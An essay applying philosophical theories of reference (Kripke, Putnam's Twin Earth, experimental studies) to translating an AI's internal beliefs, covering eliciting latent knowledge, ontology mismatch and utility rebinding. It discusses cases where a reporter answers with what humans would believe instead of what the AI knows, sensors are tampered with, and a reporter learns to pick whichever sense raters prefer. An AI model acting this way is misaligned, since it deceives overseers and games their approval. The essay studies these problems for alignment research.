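# Causal and natural-kind theories of reference as a guide to translating an AI's beliefs

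## How words refer, and why translating an AI's beliefs depends on it

A theory of reference explains how a word comes to stand for a particular thing, kind or property, called the word's referent. Philosophers of language study reference mostly through examples of people talking to each other, but it also bears on the AI safety problem of getting an honest answer from an AI that doesn't sort the world into the same categories as we do.

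Suppose someone asks "Is the diamond still in the room?" of an AI that predicts what a security camera will show. The AI predicts the images very well, but no part of it is labeled "diamond". It may track the positions of atoms, or quantities that no human language has a word for. Nobody can judge whether its answer matches what it has computed without first settling which of those quantities "diamond" refers to. The causal-historical theory of reference might settle this. It holds that a word refers to what its uses trace back to through a suitable chain of causes.

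### A predictor, a reporter and a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond and has so many sensors and actuators that an AI has to operate it. The AI takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, predicts the footage that would follow, and searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. A person watching the footage cannot tell these outcomes apart, but an AI that correctly predicts what a compromised camera will show must have taken the tampering into account somewhere.

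That "somewhere" is the AI's world model, the internal structure it uses to represent and predict the world. Christiano and colleagues picture a world model as a network of variables. A variable is a quantity that can take different values, such as the voltage on a wire or the location of a diamond, and arrows between variables show which depend on which. The AI fills in what it knows (the first stretch of footage, the planned actions) and computes probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues grant that real neural networks are messier than this, but they doubt that the mess would make honest answers easier to get.

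The predictor is the part of the AI that models the world. To question it, developers add a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents as true. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what the camera will show and answers with what a human observer would believe. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and fools the camera watching it. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The two agree on questions that human trainers can check, so human labels alone may not separate them.

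Eliciting latent knowledge is the task of training a reporter that tells people what the AI knows but they cannot see. Christiano and colleagues want a method that succeeds in the worst case. They reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible world model, however unlikely, for which it would produce the wrong reporter. They worry that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find a replacement.

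For Christiano and colleagues, the hardest cases involve ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic categories of an AI's world model and those of a human's. Some mismatches are harmless. If the AI has a variable for what occupies each point in space, and the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, a program can loop over the points until it finds the diamond and then report "in the vault" or "out of the country". A harder case is an AI that thinks in atoms while its users think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches with no tidy description, in which the AI's variables are foreign to us rather than larger or smaller than ours.

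They work one example through in detail, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Certain patterns of cells persist and drift across the grid like objects. The human in the example thinks only in objects and the AI only in cells. When someone asks how likely it is that object *o* is at place *l* at time *t*, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the cell histories *h* that contain the matching pattern *c(o)*:

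P(*o* at *l* at *t*) = Σ P(*h*), over every *h* in which *c(o)* appears at *l* at time *t*.

The whole difficulty is finding *c*, the function that pairs each human object with a pattern of cells. Christiano and colleagues can supply *c* here because they designed both models, but nobody has such a function for "diamond" and a real predictor. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They sketch an approach that translates from the predictor's variables to the world, then from the world to the human's variables. The second step connects human concepts to the things they stand for, which is the connection that theories of reference try to explain. Christiano and colleagues think a better philosophical understanding of this connection might help, though they are not sure that a solution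 needs one.

Later formal work has left the gap open. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty exactly. An answer *y* to a question about variable *Y* is honest if, for every alternative value *y′*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | observations),

where the probabilities come from the AI's own model. For this to make sense, *Y* has to be in that model. Friedl and colleagues secure this by assumption: the AI and its developers share one set of variables, and every question points unambiguously to one of them. They list the assumption among their limitations, and wonder what an honest answer would even be when the variable in the question corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

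### Description theory, and what ignorance does to it

Until the 1970s, most philosophers would have said that a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* explains that this description theory accounts for how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news to someone, even though both names stand for the planet Venus, because the speaker attaches a different description to each name. The theory also suggests an obvious way to translate "diamond", which is to list what people believe about diamonds (clear, hard, sparkling, expensive) and search the AI's model for whatever fits best.

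In *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, Kripke attacked this account of proper names. As he set it out, a name refers to whichever single object has most of the properties the speaker believes its bearer has. His objection from ignorance is that speakers often know too little for this to work. Most people who can talk about Cicero think of him only as a famous Roman orator, and a man in the street may know of Richard Feynman only that he was "a physicist or something". Both names still refer, even though neither description singles anyone out.

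Kripke's objection from error begins with an invented story. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Only Schmidt fits the description, so under the description theory these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke argues that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him. He also gives real examples of such errors. People credit the mathematician Peano with axioms that Dedekind found first, and some think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, but nobody concludes that "Peano" is a name for Dedekind.

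Heck's *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* reviews an empirical challenge to the Gödel story. In 2004, Edouard Machery and three colleagues presented the story to survey subjects, and 58% of the Westerners but only 29% of the East Asians gave Kripke's answer. Heck replies that the survey question, which asked whom the speaker is "talking about", can mean either the person the speaker has in mind or the person to whom the name refers in the speaker's language. To show how easily people take it the first way, Heck told 39 subjects about a girl who wrongly believes that her neighbour Bob used to play professional baseball, and who speaks of "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". Unknown to her, a woman in the same building really did play. All but one subject answered that the girl was talking about Bob, even though the phrase does not fit him. That makes the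 survey weak evidence against Kripke, whose claim was about what the name itself refers to. The same distinction applies in the vault, where a guard who points at a glass copy and asks about "the diamond" has the copy in mind, although the word does not refer to glass.

In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt (2021) considers the argument from ignorance and error Kripke's most powerful. He rests it mainly on everyday cases, so it does not depend on the Gödel case. Anyone can think of more everyday cases, and later experiments on how people use names have supported them.

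Defenders of description theory have looked for descriptions that even ignorant speakers possess, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the proof". Kripke answers that if everyone in a community fixed the name's referent that way, they would all be attributing the proof to whomever they attribute it to, and nobody would have said who that is. A cleverer version, causal descriptivism, puts the causal history inside the description. The speaker means "the thing that stands in relation R to my current use of this name", where R is whatever relation the causal theorist thinks matters. Devitt replies that speakers would need to know R, which not even causal theorists should suppose they have discovered. He adds that if the referent does stand in R to the name, R explains the reference by itself, so the description in the speaker's head is redundant.

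Matching descriptions is therefore a poor guide to translation. A hammer can break a diamond, but many people believe it can't. A translator that looked for diamonds in an accurate world model by searching for unbreakable stones would find none.

### Grounding, borrowing and use

Kripke's alternative starts with an event in which people apply a word to something they are in causal contact with, as when parents name a baby who is in front of them. Kripke calls this event a baptism, and Devitt calls it a grounding. Kripke allows some exceptions. For example, the astronomer Leverrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of others. According to Devitt, the name attaches to the object on which the namer's perception is focused. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he stresses that people usually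 ground a name many times, in later encounters with its bearer.

The same entry extends the account to words for natural kinds, which are classes whose members share an underlying nature that explains their observable features. People ground such a word in samples, and it then refers to everything with the same internal structure as those samples. "Gold", for example, refers to whatever has atomic number 79. "Diamond" is also a natural-kind word. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story is the standard argument for treating such words this way.

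Most speakers were not present at any grounding. They rely on reference borrowing, which means acquiring a word's referent from other speakers without contact with the thing itself. Kripke requires only that someone who learns a name intend, at that moment, to use it for whatever the teacher uses it for. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has a causal link to the emperor but has not borrowed the reference. A borrower need not be able to pick out the referent or remember where he learned the name. Kripke imagines a speaker who learned "Cicero" from people discussing the orator but misremembers and thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the chain of speakers through which he actually got the name.

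A name's reference is already fixed when someone uses it. A present use of "Cicero" refers to Cicero because it comes from an ability with the name that in fact leads back to him. Devitt insists that speakers need not intend to defer to earlier speakers when they use the name, and that critics such as John Searle misread Kripke on this. Another common misreading, more dangerous for anyone building a translator, is that the causal theory makes a word refer to whatever causes someone to utter it. Raatikainen warns against this in *Theories of Reference*. A friend's question may well cause me to say "Aristotle," but the name does not refer to the question.

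Kripke offered this as a better picture than the description theorists had, and said explicitly that it was not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He knew that the bare picture gets some cases wrong. A causal chain may run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name today are probably not talking about him. The picture also relies on the notion of reference, which it might seem to explain, because someone who borrows a name has to intend to keep its reference. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, follows the philosopher Gareth Evans in using the phrase "reference-preserving links" to cover whatever a chain needs beyond causation.

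### The standard for translation

Applied to an AI, the causal-historical picture becomes a procedure:

1. Take past human uses of a word, above all those in which people applied it to something in front of them.
2. Locate those uses in the AI's own model of history, and follow the model back to what caused them.
3. Find the variable that stands for the right cause. That variable is the word's translation, and the reporter answers questions about the word by consulting it.

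For "diamond", the relevant history includes miners sorting stones, jewellers teaching apprentices and parents explaining a ring to a child. An AI with a good model of the past represents these events in some form, even if in terms of atoms. The procedure's main advantage over matching descriptions is that it doesn't require the AI to share our beliefs about diamonds, or those beliefs to be true.

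The standard could define the correct translation or help find it in practice, and it makes sense to test it on both tasks but judge each separately. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes semantics, which concerns what a symbol means (for instance, that "+" means addition), from metasemantics, which concerns what gives it that meaning (perhaps the way a community uses the sign). The standard is a metasemantic proposal about human words, and as a definition it could be right even if nobody could ever apply it. Chalmers thinks that a complete theory of what gives mental states their content, together with full knowledge of an AI's computations and surroundings, should reveal what the AI believes, but that we have nothing close to such a theory. He says that theories based on a state's causes work well for perception and less well for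 abstract concepts such as democracy, which gives some reason to expect the standard to work better for "diamond" than for words like "democracy".

Using the standard to find translations raises a difficulty, because its second step requires someone to recognise human speech inside an unfamiliar world model, which is already a translation task. This may be one of the easier parts of translation, since recorded speech and writing can reach an AI as data, close to its observations, whereas the things people were speaking about may lie much deeper in the model. The demand for worst-case success applies to the practical task of finding translations. Better tools might make a sound but hard-to-apply definition usable, but they would not help with a definition that selects the wrong variable, because even a flawless search would then find the wrong one.

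Which variable a causal theory selects depends on what counts as the "right cause". Suppose a jeweller picks up a stone and tells her apprentice, "This is a diamond." The causes of her remark include the apprentice's question, her own belief that the stone is a diamond, the light from its facets, the dealer's invoice, the stone itself and the arrangement of carbon atoms that makes it sparkle. A detailed enough world model could have a variable for each. Causal-historical theorists want the word to refer to the stone, or the kind it belongs to, but neither Kripke nor Devitt claims to have a rule that would pick it out from the other causes.

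## Water on Twin Earth and the natural-kind theory

Hilary Putnam proposed a rule for telling the right cause from the others when a word names a kind of stuff. On his account, "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people have called "water", even if nobody yet knows what makes it the same. He argued for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) with a story about two planets. The story became the best-known argument for semantic externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

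### Two planets in 1750

Putnam attacked two assumptions that he found throughout earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means consists of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things of which the word is true. He read "psychological state" narrowly, as a state a person could be in no matter what else existed. Being jealous of a rival does not qualify, because it requires the rival to exist. Together, the assumptions imply that two people in the same narrow state use a word for the same things.

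Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and some of its people speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and rain has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. Under normal conditions it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. After analysing a sample, they would report home that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

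Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth. They share every belief, feeling and passing thought about the stuff they call "water". Putnam holds that they were nevertheless talking about different liquids, although their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find this out. The argument runs as follows:

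1. In 1750, Oscar and his twin are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. On each planet, "water" referred to the same stuff in 1750 as in 1950.
3. In 1950, it referred only to H2O on Earth and only to XYZ on Twin Earth.
4. So in 1750, Oscar and his twin referred to different liquids.
5. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not fix what the word refers to.

Most of the controversy is about the second premise, that reference stayed the same as chemistry advanced. A well-known objection to the first premise is that human bodies are mostly water, so a twin raised on XYZ could not match Oscar molecule for molecule. But the argument only needs their minds to match, and Putnam had another example in which the bodies can match too.

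### Elms, beeches and the people who can tell

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He had the same concept of both, roughly a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Suppose Twin Earth has both trees but its people have swapped the names. Putnam's molecule-for-molecule duplicate there would refer to beeches when he said "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

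With elms, the difference between the twins comes from the people around them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most people can leave the test to experts. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. He guessed that every linguistic community has some words of this sort, though other words, such as "chair", need no experts.

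In the water story, there were no experts to rely on in 1750, so the difference in reference comes from the physical surroundings instead. Raatikainen (2020), in *In Defense of Semantic Externalism*, argues that both other people and surroundings can help fix reference, but he doubts that present-day experts play the role Putnam gave them. Like Kripke, he gives that role to earlier speakers.

When an AI is asked about diamonds, a translator can take "diamond" to refer to the kind of stone people originally named, and use gemmologists' judgements as good evidence about which stones are diamonds. If living gemmologists fixed the word's referent, the translator could apply their current test, but then a stone that fooled every gemmologist would be a diamond.

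### The same-liquid relation

To show that reference held steady, Putnam looked at what happens when someone teaches the word. A teacher points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". She takes for granted that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of what she and other speakers have called "water" on other occasions. If the glass turns out to contain gin, she does not want the lesson to stand. For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid when they share their important physical properties. This gives the rule:

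*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as most of the stuff people actually called "water".

The word "actually" rules out another reading, on which water in any imagined world is whatever fills the glass when a speaker in that world says "this is water". Putnam wrote the two readings side by side. In simplified form they are:

- Rejected: for every world *W* and every *x* in *W*, *x* is water ⇔ *x* is the same liquid as the sample in *W*.
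- Accepted: for every world *W* and every *x* in *W*, *x* is water ⇔ *x* is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

Under the accepted reading, a world whose lakes contain XYZ has no water in its lakes. Putnam compared "water" to words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. Water is stuff that relevantly resembles the water around here.

The rule doesn't mention anyone's beliefs about water, so a whole community's beliefs about it can be false. Putnam's example is a hypothetical piece of metal that passed every test for gold the Greeks had in Archimedes' time, but that a modern laboratory can easily distinguish from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam says he would have been wrong. Putnam thinks we are entitled to say so, using the best theory we have. He adds that Archimedes could have come to agree without learning any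 modern theory. If someone had melted the metal in front of him and it had separated into two metals, he would have seen that it behaved differently from the other things he called gold, and would have begun to doubt that it was gold.

The word "most" limits how wrong a community can be. It can be wrong about what water is made of and about many particular samples, but not about most of its samples, because those set the standard. A translator can therefore trust past human labels as a body without trusting any one of them. If people labelled a glass stone "diamond", it should stand out in an accurate world model from the other stones with that label.

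The rule also explains how chemists could discover what "water" had referred to all along. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of research, and later research may overturn the answer. A speaker in either 1750 or 1950 could have pointed to Lake Michigan as an example of water, and the standard for being water did not change between those years. According to Putnam, people in 1750 would have mistaken XYZ for the liquid in the lake, while people a century later would have known that the two were different.

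But the rule doesn't specify which physical properties are the important ones. Haukioja, discussing a related argument, points out that "same substance" means "same chemical structure" only if one adds that as a separate premise, which neither the theory of reference nor any laboratory result establishes. *Externalism without Essentialism* goes further and argues that Putnam cannot support his own verdict about XYZ once he gives up the idea that substances have essences. Raatikainen concedes that the rule may leave some cases open, such as heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one. He replies that XYZ is not such a case, because in the story its underlying structure is radically different from water's. This reply saves the argument about Oscar, but it is less help to a translator working with a very detailed model of physics, which may contain many borderline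 cases like heavy water. The translator also faces the qua problem, that any sample belongs to many kinds at once.

### Two identical networks

The Twin Earth argument applies to AI with little change. Suppose engineers on each planet build a predictor to the same design, with the same starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They train it on local recordings of people talking, pouring, drinking and swimming. None of the recordings contains a measurement that distinguishes H2O from XYZ, so the two datasets match bit for bit, and the two networks end up identical. Each has a variable, *V*, that tracks the clear, drinkable liquid.

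Now suppose that someone invents a perfect tool for reading networks. It takes the weights *θ* as input and returns the thing in the world that *V* stands for. Because *θ* is the same for both networks, the tool must return the same answer for both. If *V* stands for the liquid that shaped it in training, the right answers are H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so the tool is wrong about at least one of them. Building a better tool of the same type would not help. A correct method needs a second input, the history *h*, which includes the facts about which liquid was in front of the cameras:

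referent = *f*(*θ*, *h*).

In this version of the case, a translator on either planet would still be right to translate "water" as *V*, because both stand for H2O on Earth and both stand for XYZ on Twin Earth. The difference affects whether particular answers are true. If someone ships a flask of XYZ to Earth, Earth's network will report that it holds water, and the report will be false.

With a richer world model, even the choice of variable depends on history. Suppose both predictors also learn from a shared archive that describes the two planets and their liquids, but nothing in their data indicates which planet they are on. Each network now has one variable for whether a tank contains H2O and another for whether it contains XYZ. Both networks then learn that a certain tank contains XYZ, and a user asks whether the tank contains water. The right answer depends on where the user's community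 got its samples, so it is "no" on Earth and "yes" on Twin Earth, although nothing inside the networks differs.

Real developers have more than the weights to work with. They know which planet they are on, they can keep their training data, and they can record who labelled it and what those people were looking at. So the argument shows only that a dictionary from an AI's variables to English can't come from the weights alone, not that translation is hopeless. Some existing methods already use part of the history. When researchers train a small classifier to predict human labels from a network's internal activity, the labels come from people who may have been in contact with the things they labelled.

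### Attempts to put meaning back in the head

Internalists hold that a speaker's narrow mental states fix what words refer to. Their most popular reply to Putnam is that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids. Raatikainen finds versions of this reply in John Searle, D. H. Mellor, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, among others, and notes that Crane later gave it up. On this view, the reference of "water" must have narrowed to H2O at some point after chemists analysed it.

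Raatikainen gives several answers, some stronger than others. He says that ruling out cases like Oscar's amounts to claiming that substances can't differ unless people can observe a difference. But an internalist can accept that H2O and XYZ differ and deny only that an eighteenth-century word distinguished them.

His other answers are better. If the meaning of "water" had changed with the chemistry, it would be unclear what the chemists had discovered the composition of. He also borrows a variant from Kim Sterelny, in which XYZ is foul and poisonous to us, as H2O is to people on Twin Earth. The twins can still be in the same psychological state, as long as different body chemistries can support it, but hardly anyone would say that Oscar's word "water" covered a liquid that would poison him.

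An internalist might say that in 1750 it was undecided whether "water" covered XYZ, and that chemists later made the word more precise. This is hard to rule out for water, but it fits gold less well. Raatikainen, following a later essay of Putnam's, recounts that Archimedes set out to learn whether something could pass the standard tests for gold and still not be gold. If "gold" had meant whatever passed those tests, he would have had nothing to investigate.

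Searle and others object to the elm example on the grounds that someone who can't tell elms from beeches does not fully understand the word "elm". Raatikainen replies that this may be true, but that the issue is whether such a person can refer to elms. When that person asks what elm leaves look like, he is asking about elms, and an answer about beech leaves would be wrong.

Some internalists include the community in the speaker's description, so that "Aristotle" means the person whom people around me call "Aristotle". Raatikainen points out that Oscar and his twin would then be talking about different men, because they live in different communities. What the name refers to would therefore still depend partly on something outside the speaker's head.

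Slezak (2013), in *Semantics*, doubts the intuition itself. Readers of the Twin Earth story know the chemistry that Oscar doesn't, and Slezak thinks they reach Putnam's verdict by unwittingly taking the position of an all-knowing narrator. He compares the result to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. He also cites Noam Chomsky's view that people can have no intuitions about what a replica's word refers to, because "reference" in this sense is a technical term that philosophers invented.

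This criticism has force if the aim is to explain what Oscar does. Oscar and his twin will both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, whichever liquid is in it. In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, Segal therefore argues that psychology does not need to give everyday concepts such as water or tiger any content that works like reference.

People who ask an AI questions, by contrast, want it to judge their words by facts they can't see. In the SmartVault, the predictor may really know more than the speaker, a position that Slezak's narrator only imagines, so it is no objection there that the verdict depends on this extra knowledge.

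### Whether ordinary speakers follow the rule

Putnam thought there could be no serious doubt that present-day English natural-kind words work as he described. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested this and found that ordinary speakers only partly follow his rule.

*Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates and asks how much H2O people believe there is in liquids that they do and do not call "water". Neither the believed presence of H2O nor its believed proportion predicted the use of the word well. For example, participants put the H2O content of tea at 91% and that of salt water at 83%, according to *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020). So people do not call a liquid "water" just because they think it contains enough H2O. The finding is weaker evidence about XYZ, because there are other reasons not to call tea "water",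 such as that it already has a more informative name.

Tobia and colleagues tested the Twin Earth story directly. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about gold, tigers or water on Twin Earth. In some versions the Twin Earth item had the familiar appearance and a different inner structure, and in others it differed in both. Participants chose between three statements: that the item belongs to the kind, that it does not, and that there is a sense in which it does but also a deeper sense in which it does not. When the appearance matched, they answered as follows:

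| Twin Earth item | In one sense yes, in another no | Belongs | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of participants gave Putnam's verdict on water without qualification, but 81% did when the liquid also looked and behaved unlike water.

The two-sense answer may be popular partly because of its wording, since there is "a sense in which" many things are true. In a second experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 182 people to rate their agreement with each half of the statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.73 for "is" and 4.39 for "is not truly", both only slightly above the midpoint of 4. In an earlier study by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), only 17% chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no".

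Tobia and colleagues also varied the purpose of the question, without offering people a two-sense answer. They told 456 people about a dispute over whether the Twin Earth item belonged to the kind. For some, the dispute arose from a university rule about what science students must receive for their practical tests. For others, it arose from a town rule, such as one against making home pools of water without approval. People were more willing to count the item as a member of the kind under the town rule than under the university rule. The same difference appeared with a more realistic case, salmon whose genes a laboratory had altered, among 150 people online and 193 graduate students at elite universities. The effects were small, with context accounting for about 4 to 7% of the variation in answers.

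In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä ran three experiments and likewise found that people rely on both appearance and underlying nature. They also found that people judge whether a new sample belongs to a kind by degree, and more favorably the more it resembles familiar samples. Putnam's rule does not predict this, because it makes being water depend on a single relation that a sample either has or lacks.

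The most sobering results come from *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter 2021). Devitt and Porter suspected that true-or-false questions suggest answers to people, and hoped that a test without this problem would vindicate the causal-historical theory. Their story was about the "catoblepas", which medieval scholars described as a bull-like animal with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal existed, but the descriptions came from sightings of wildebeest. Devitt and Porter asked 80 people to write what textbooks should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 clear answers, 30 treated them as real animals that people had misdescribed, and 23 treated them as nonexistent.

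Devitt and Porter then tried true-or-false questions. In one group, 34 of 38 people agreed that catoblepas were real animals that had been falsely described. In another, 33 of 40 agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Another 62 people saw both statements, one after the other, and half of them contradicted themselves.

Devitt and Porter blame the tests, including their own. Their participants had met the word "catoblepas" only minutes earlier and had no settled way of using it. Surveys about Twin Earth use familiar words, but Devitt and Porter think fantastical stories make bad tests too. They conclude that no single theory covers all words for kinds. When biologists say "echidna", they refer to animals with a certain ancestry or inner nature, whatever the animals look like. "Predator" probably refers by description, to anything that preys on other animals. Everyday words like "water"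 and "salmon" serve practical purposes as well as explanatory ones, and Devitt and Porter suspect that causes and descriptions together fix the reference of such words, as hybrid theories hold. They doubt that "water" has two meanings for most people, since a word is ambiguous only if people regularly use it with each meaning. They allow that it may have two for chemists, who use it differently in the laboratory and at home.

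### Translating a word with two senses

The experiments leave open whether "water" has two senses or one sense that mixes two criteria. Either way, a translator that consults only the variable for deep structure will sometimes contradict what people meant, and one that consults only appearance will count substances that merely look like water as water.

The sensible course is to find both variables. One represents whether a thing has the same underlying nature as most of the samples people named. The other represents whether it has the observable properties people use to recognise the kind. When the two agree, as they nearly always do, the reporter can give a plain answer. When they disagree, it should report both facts, for instance that the stone in the vault is as clear and brilliant as a diamond but is not made of carbon.

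The appearance variable represents the surface properties a thing really has, while the human-belief variable represents what people think is the case. XYZ is clear and drinkable whatever anyone believes about it. If a thief empties the vault and feeds the camera a false picture, nothing in the vault looks like a diamond, so the answer is "no" in both senses. The answers differ if the thief leaves a good imitation behind. The owner then almost certainly wants to know about the deep structure, but a reporter that silently switched to the appearance sense would report that the diamond was safe.

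Training could encourage such switching. Most of Devitt and Porter's participants accepted whichever statement about the catoblepas they saw first. If human raters are similarly accommodating, a reporter trained to win their approval may learn to use whichever sense gives the answer they prefer. Developers could guard against this by training on cases where the senses give different answers, and by marking an answer wrong if it doesn't mention the difference.

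Sometimes the reporter has to give a one-word answer. The reporter should then go by the purpose of the question, and ask about the purpose if it is unclear. A chemist who orders water for an experiment needs H2O. A town that requires approval for pools of water presumably wants to prevent drownings, so a pool of XYZ should count as water there, because a child can drown in it too.

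## Finding diamond in an AI that has learned new physics

Putnam's rule lets people name a kind of stuff before anyone knows what it is made of. The rule may also have to work when an AI learns more physics than the people who question it. The AI's world model might then contain nothing that directly matches even a scientific term such as "carbon atom".

AI safety researchers have mostly studied this problem by imagining an AI that has to make diamond, rather than one that answers questions about it. Both kinds of AI need some way to find diamond in their world models.

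### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. Programmers don't have to work out what people value, and the amount of diamond seems to have a precise definition, which is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

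The programmers could still fail in two ways. They might be wrong about what the universe consists of, and so about what a carbon atom is. Or they might know the physics but be unable to find carbon atoms in the agent's model. Arbital illustrates the second failure with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. People can interpret the output of such a program because it predicts what the agent's webcam will show. But the program may model the world in any format, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in that model. Giving the agent the goal of seeing diamonds would not solve the problem, because it could take over the webcam and show itself pictures of them.

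One way around this is to choose the format in advance. Arbital describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes composed of classical atoms, as a physicist in 1900 might have pictured them. In its models, the number 6 marks an atom as carbon, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then write the goal as a short program that counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

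Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows for that. Arbital expects it to settle on the simplest explanation that uses only basic atoms, which is that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The counting program still runs, but it counts carbon atoms in the universe outside the simulation. The agent would therefore choose its actions for their effect on diamonds in a universe that doesn't exist. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

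In Arbital's metaphor, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. It would behave exactly like an agent that believed in quantum universes but didn't care what happened in them.

Building in today's physics would avoid this failure, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental. Arbital also predicts problems well before the agent discovers any new physics. If the agent merely found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, the counting program might no longer find any to count.

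### Carrying a goal from one model to another

If a sensible agent that wanted diamonds learned nuclear physics, it would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this "utility rebinding", after the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how well it meets the agent's goal. A solution would be a general rule that turns a utility function written for the old model into one for the new model without changing the agent's goal. According to Arbital, no candidate formula is known.

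An earlier proposal covers a narrow class of models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent with a utility function *U* on the states of an old model, O₀, that comes to believe in a new model, O₁. He looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to several old states with different probabilities. The new utility of a state *s* is then the average of the old utilities:

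U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) U(*r*), over every old state *r*.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. In symbols, the best pair of maps makes this sum as small as possible:

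Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ hold each model's probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action *x*, and A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the states, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

De Blanc tried this on a robot that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The robot can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. It believes that the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program found this map:

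| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The robot should still go to the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) describes it as a preliminary examination of a problem that remains open.

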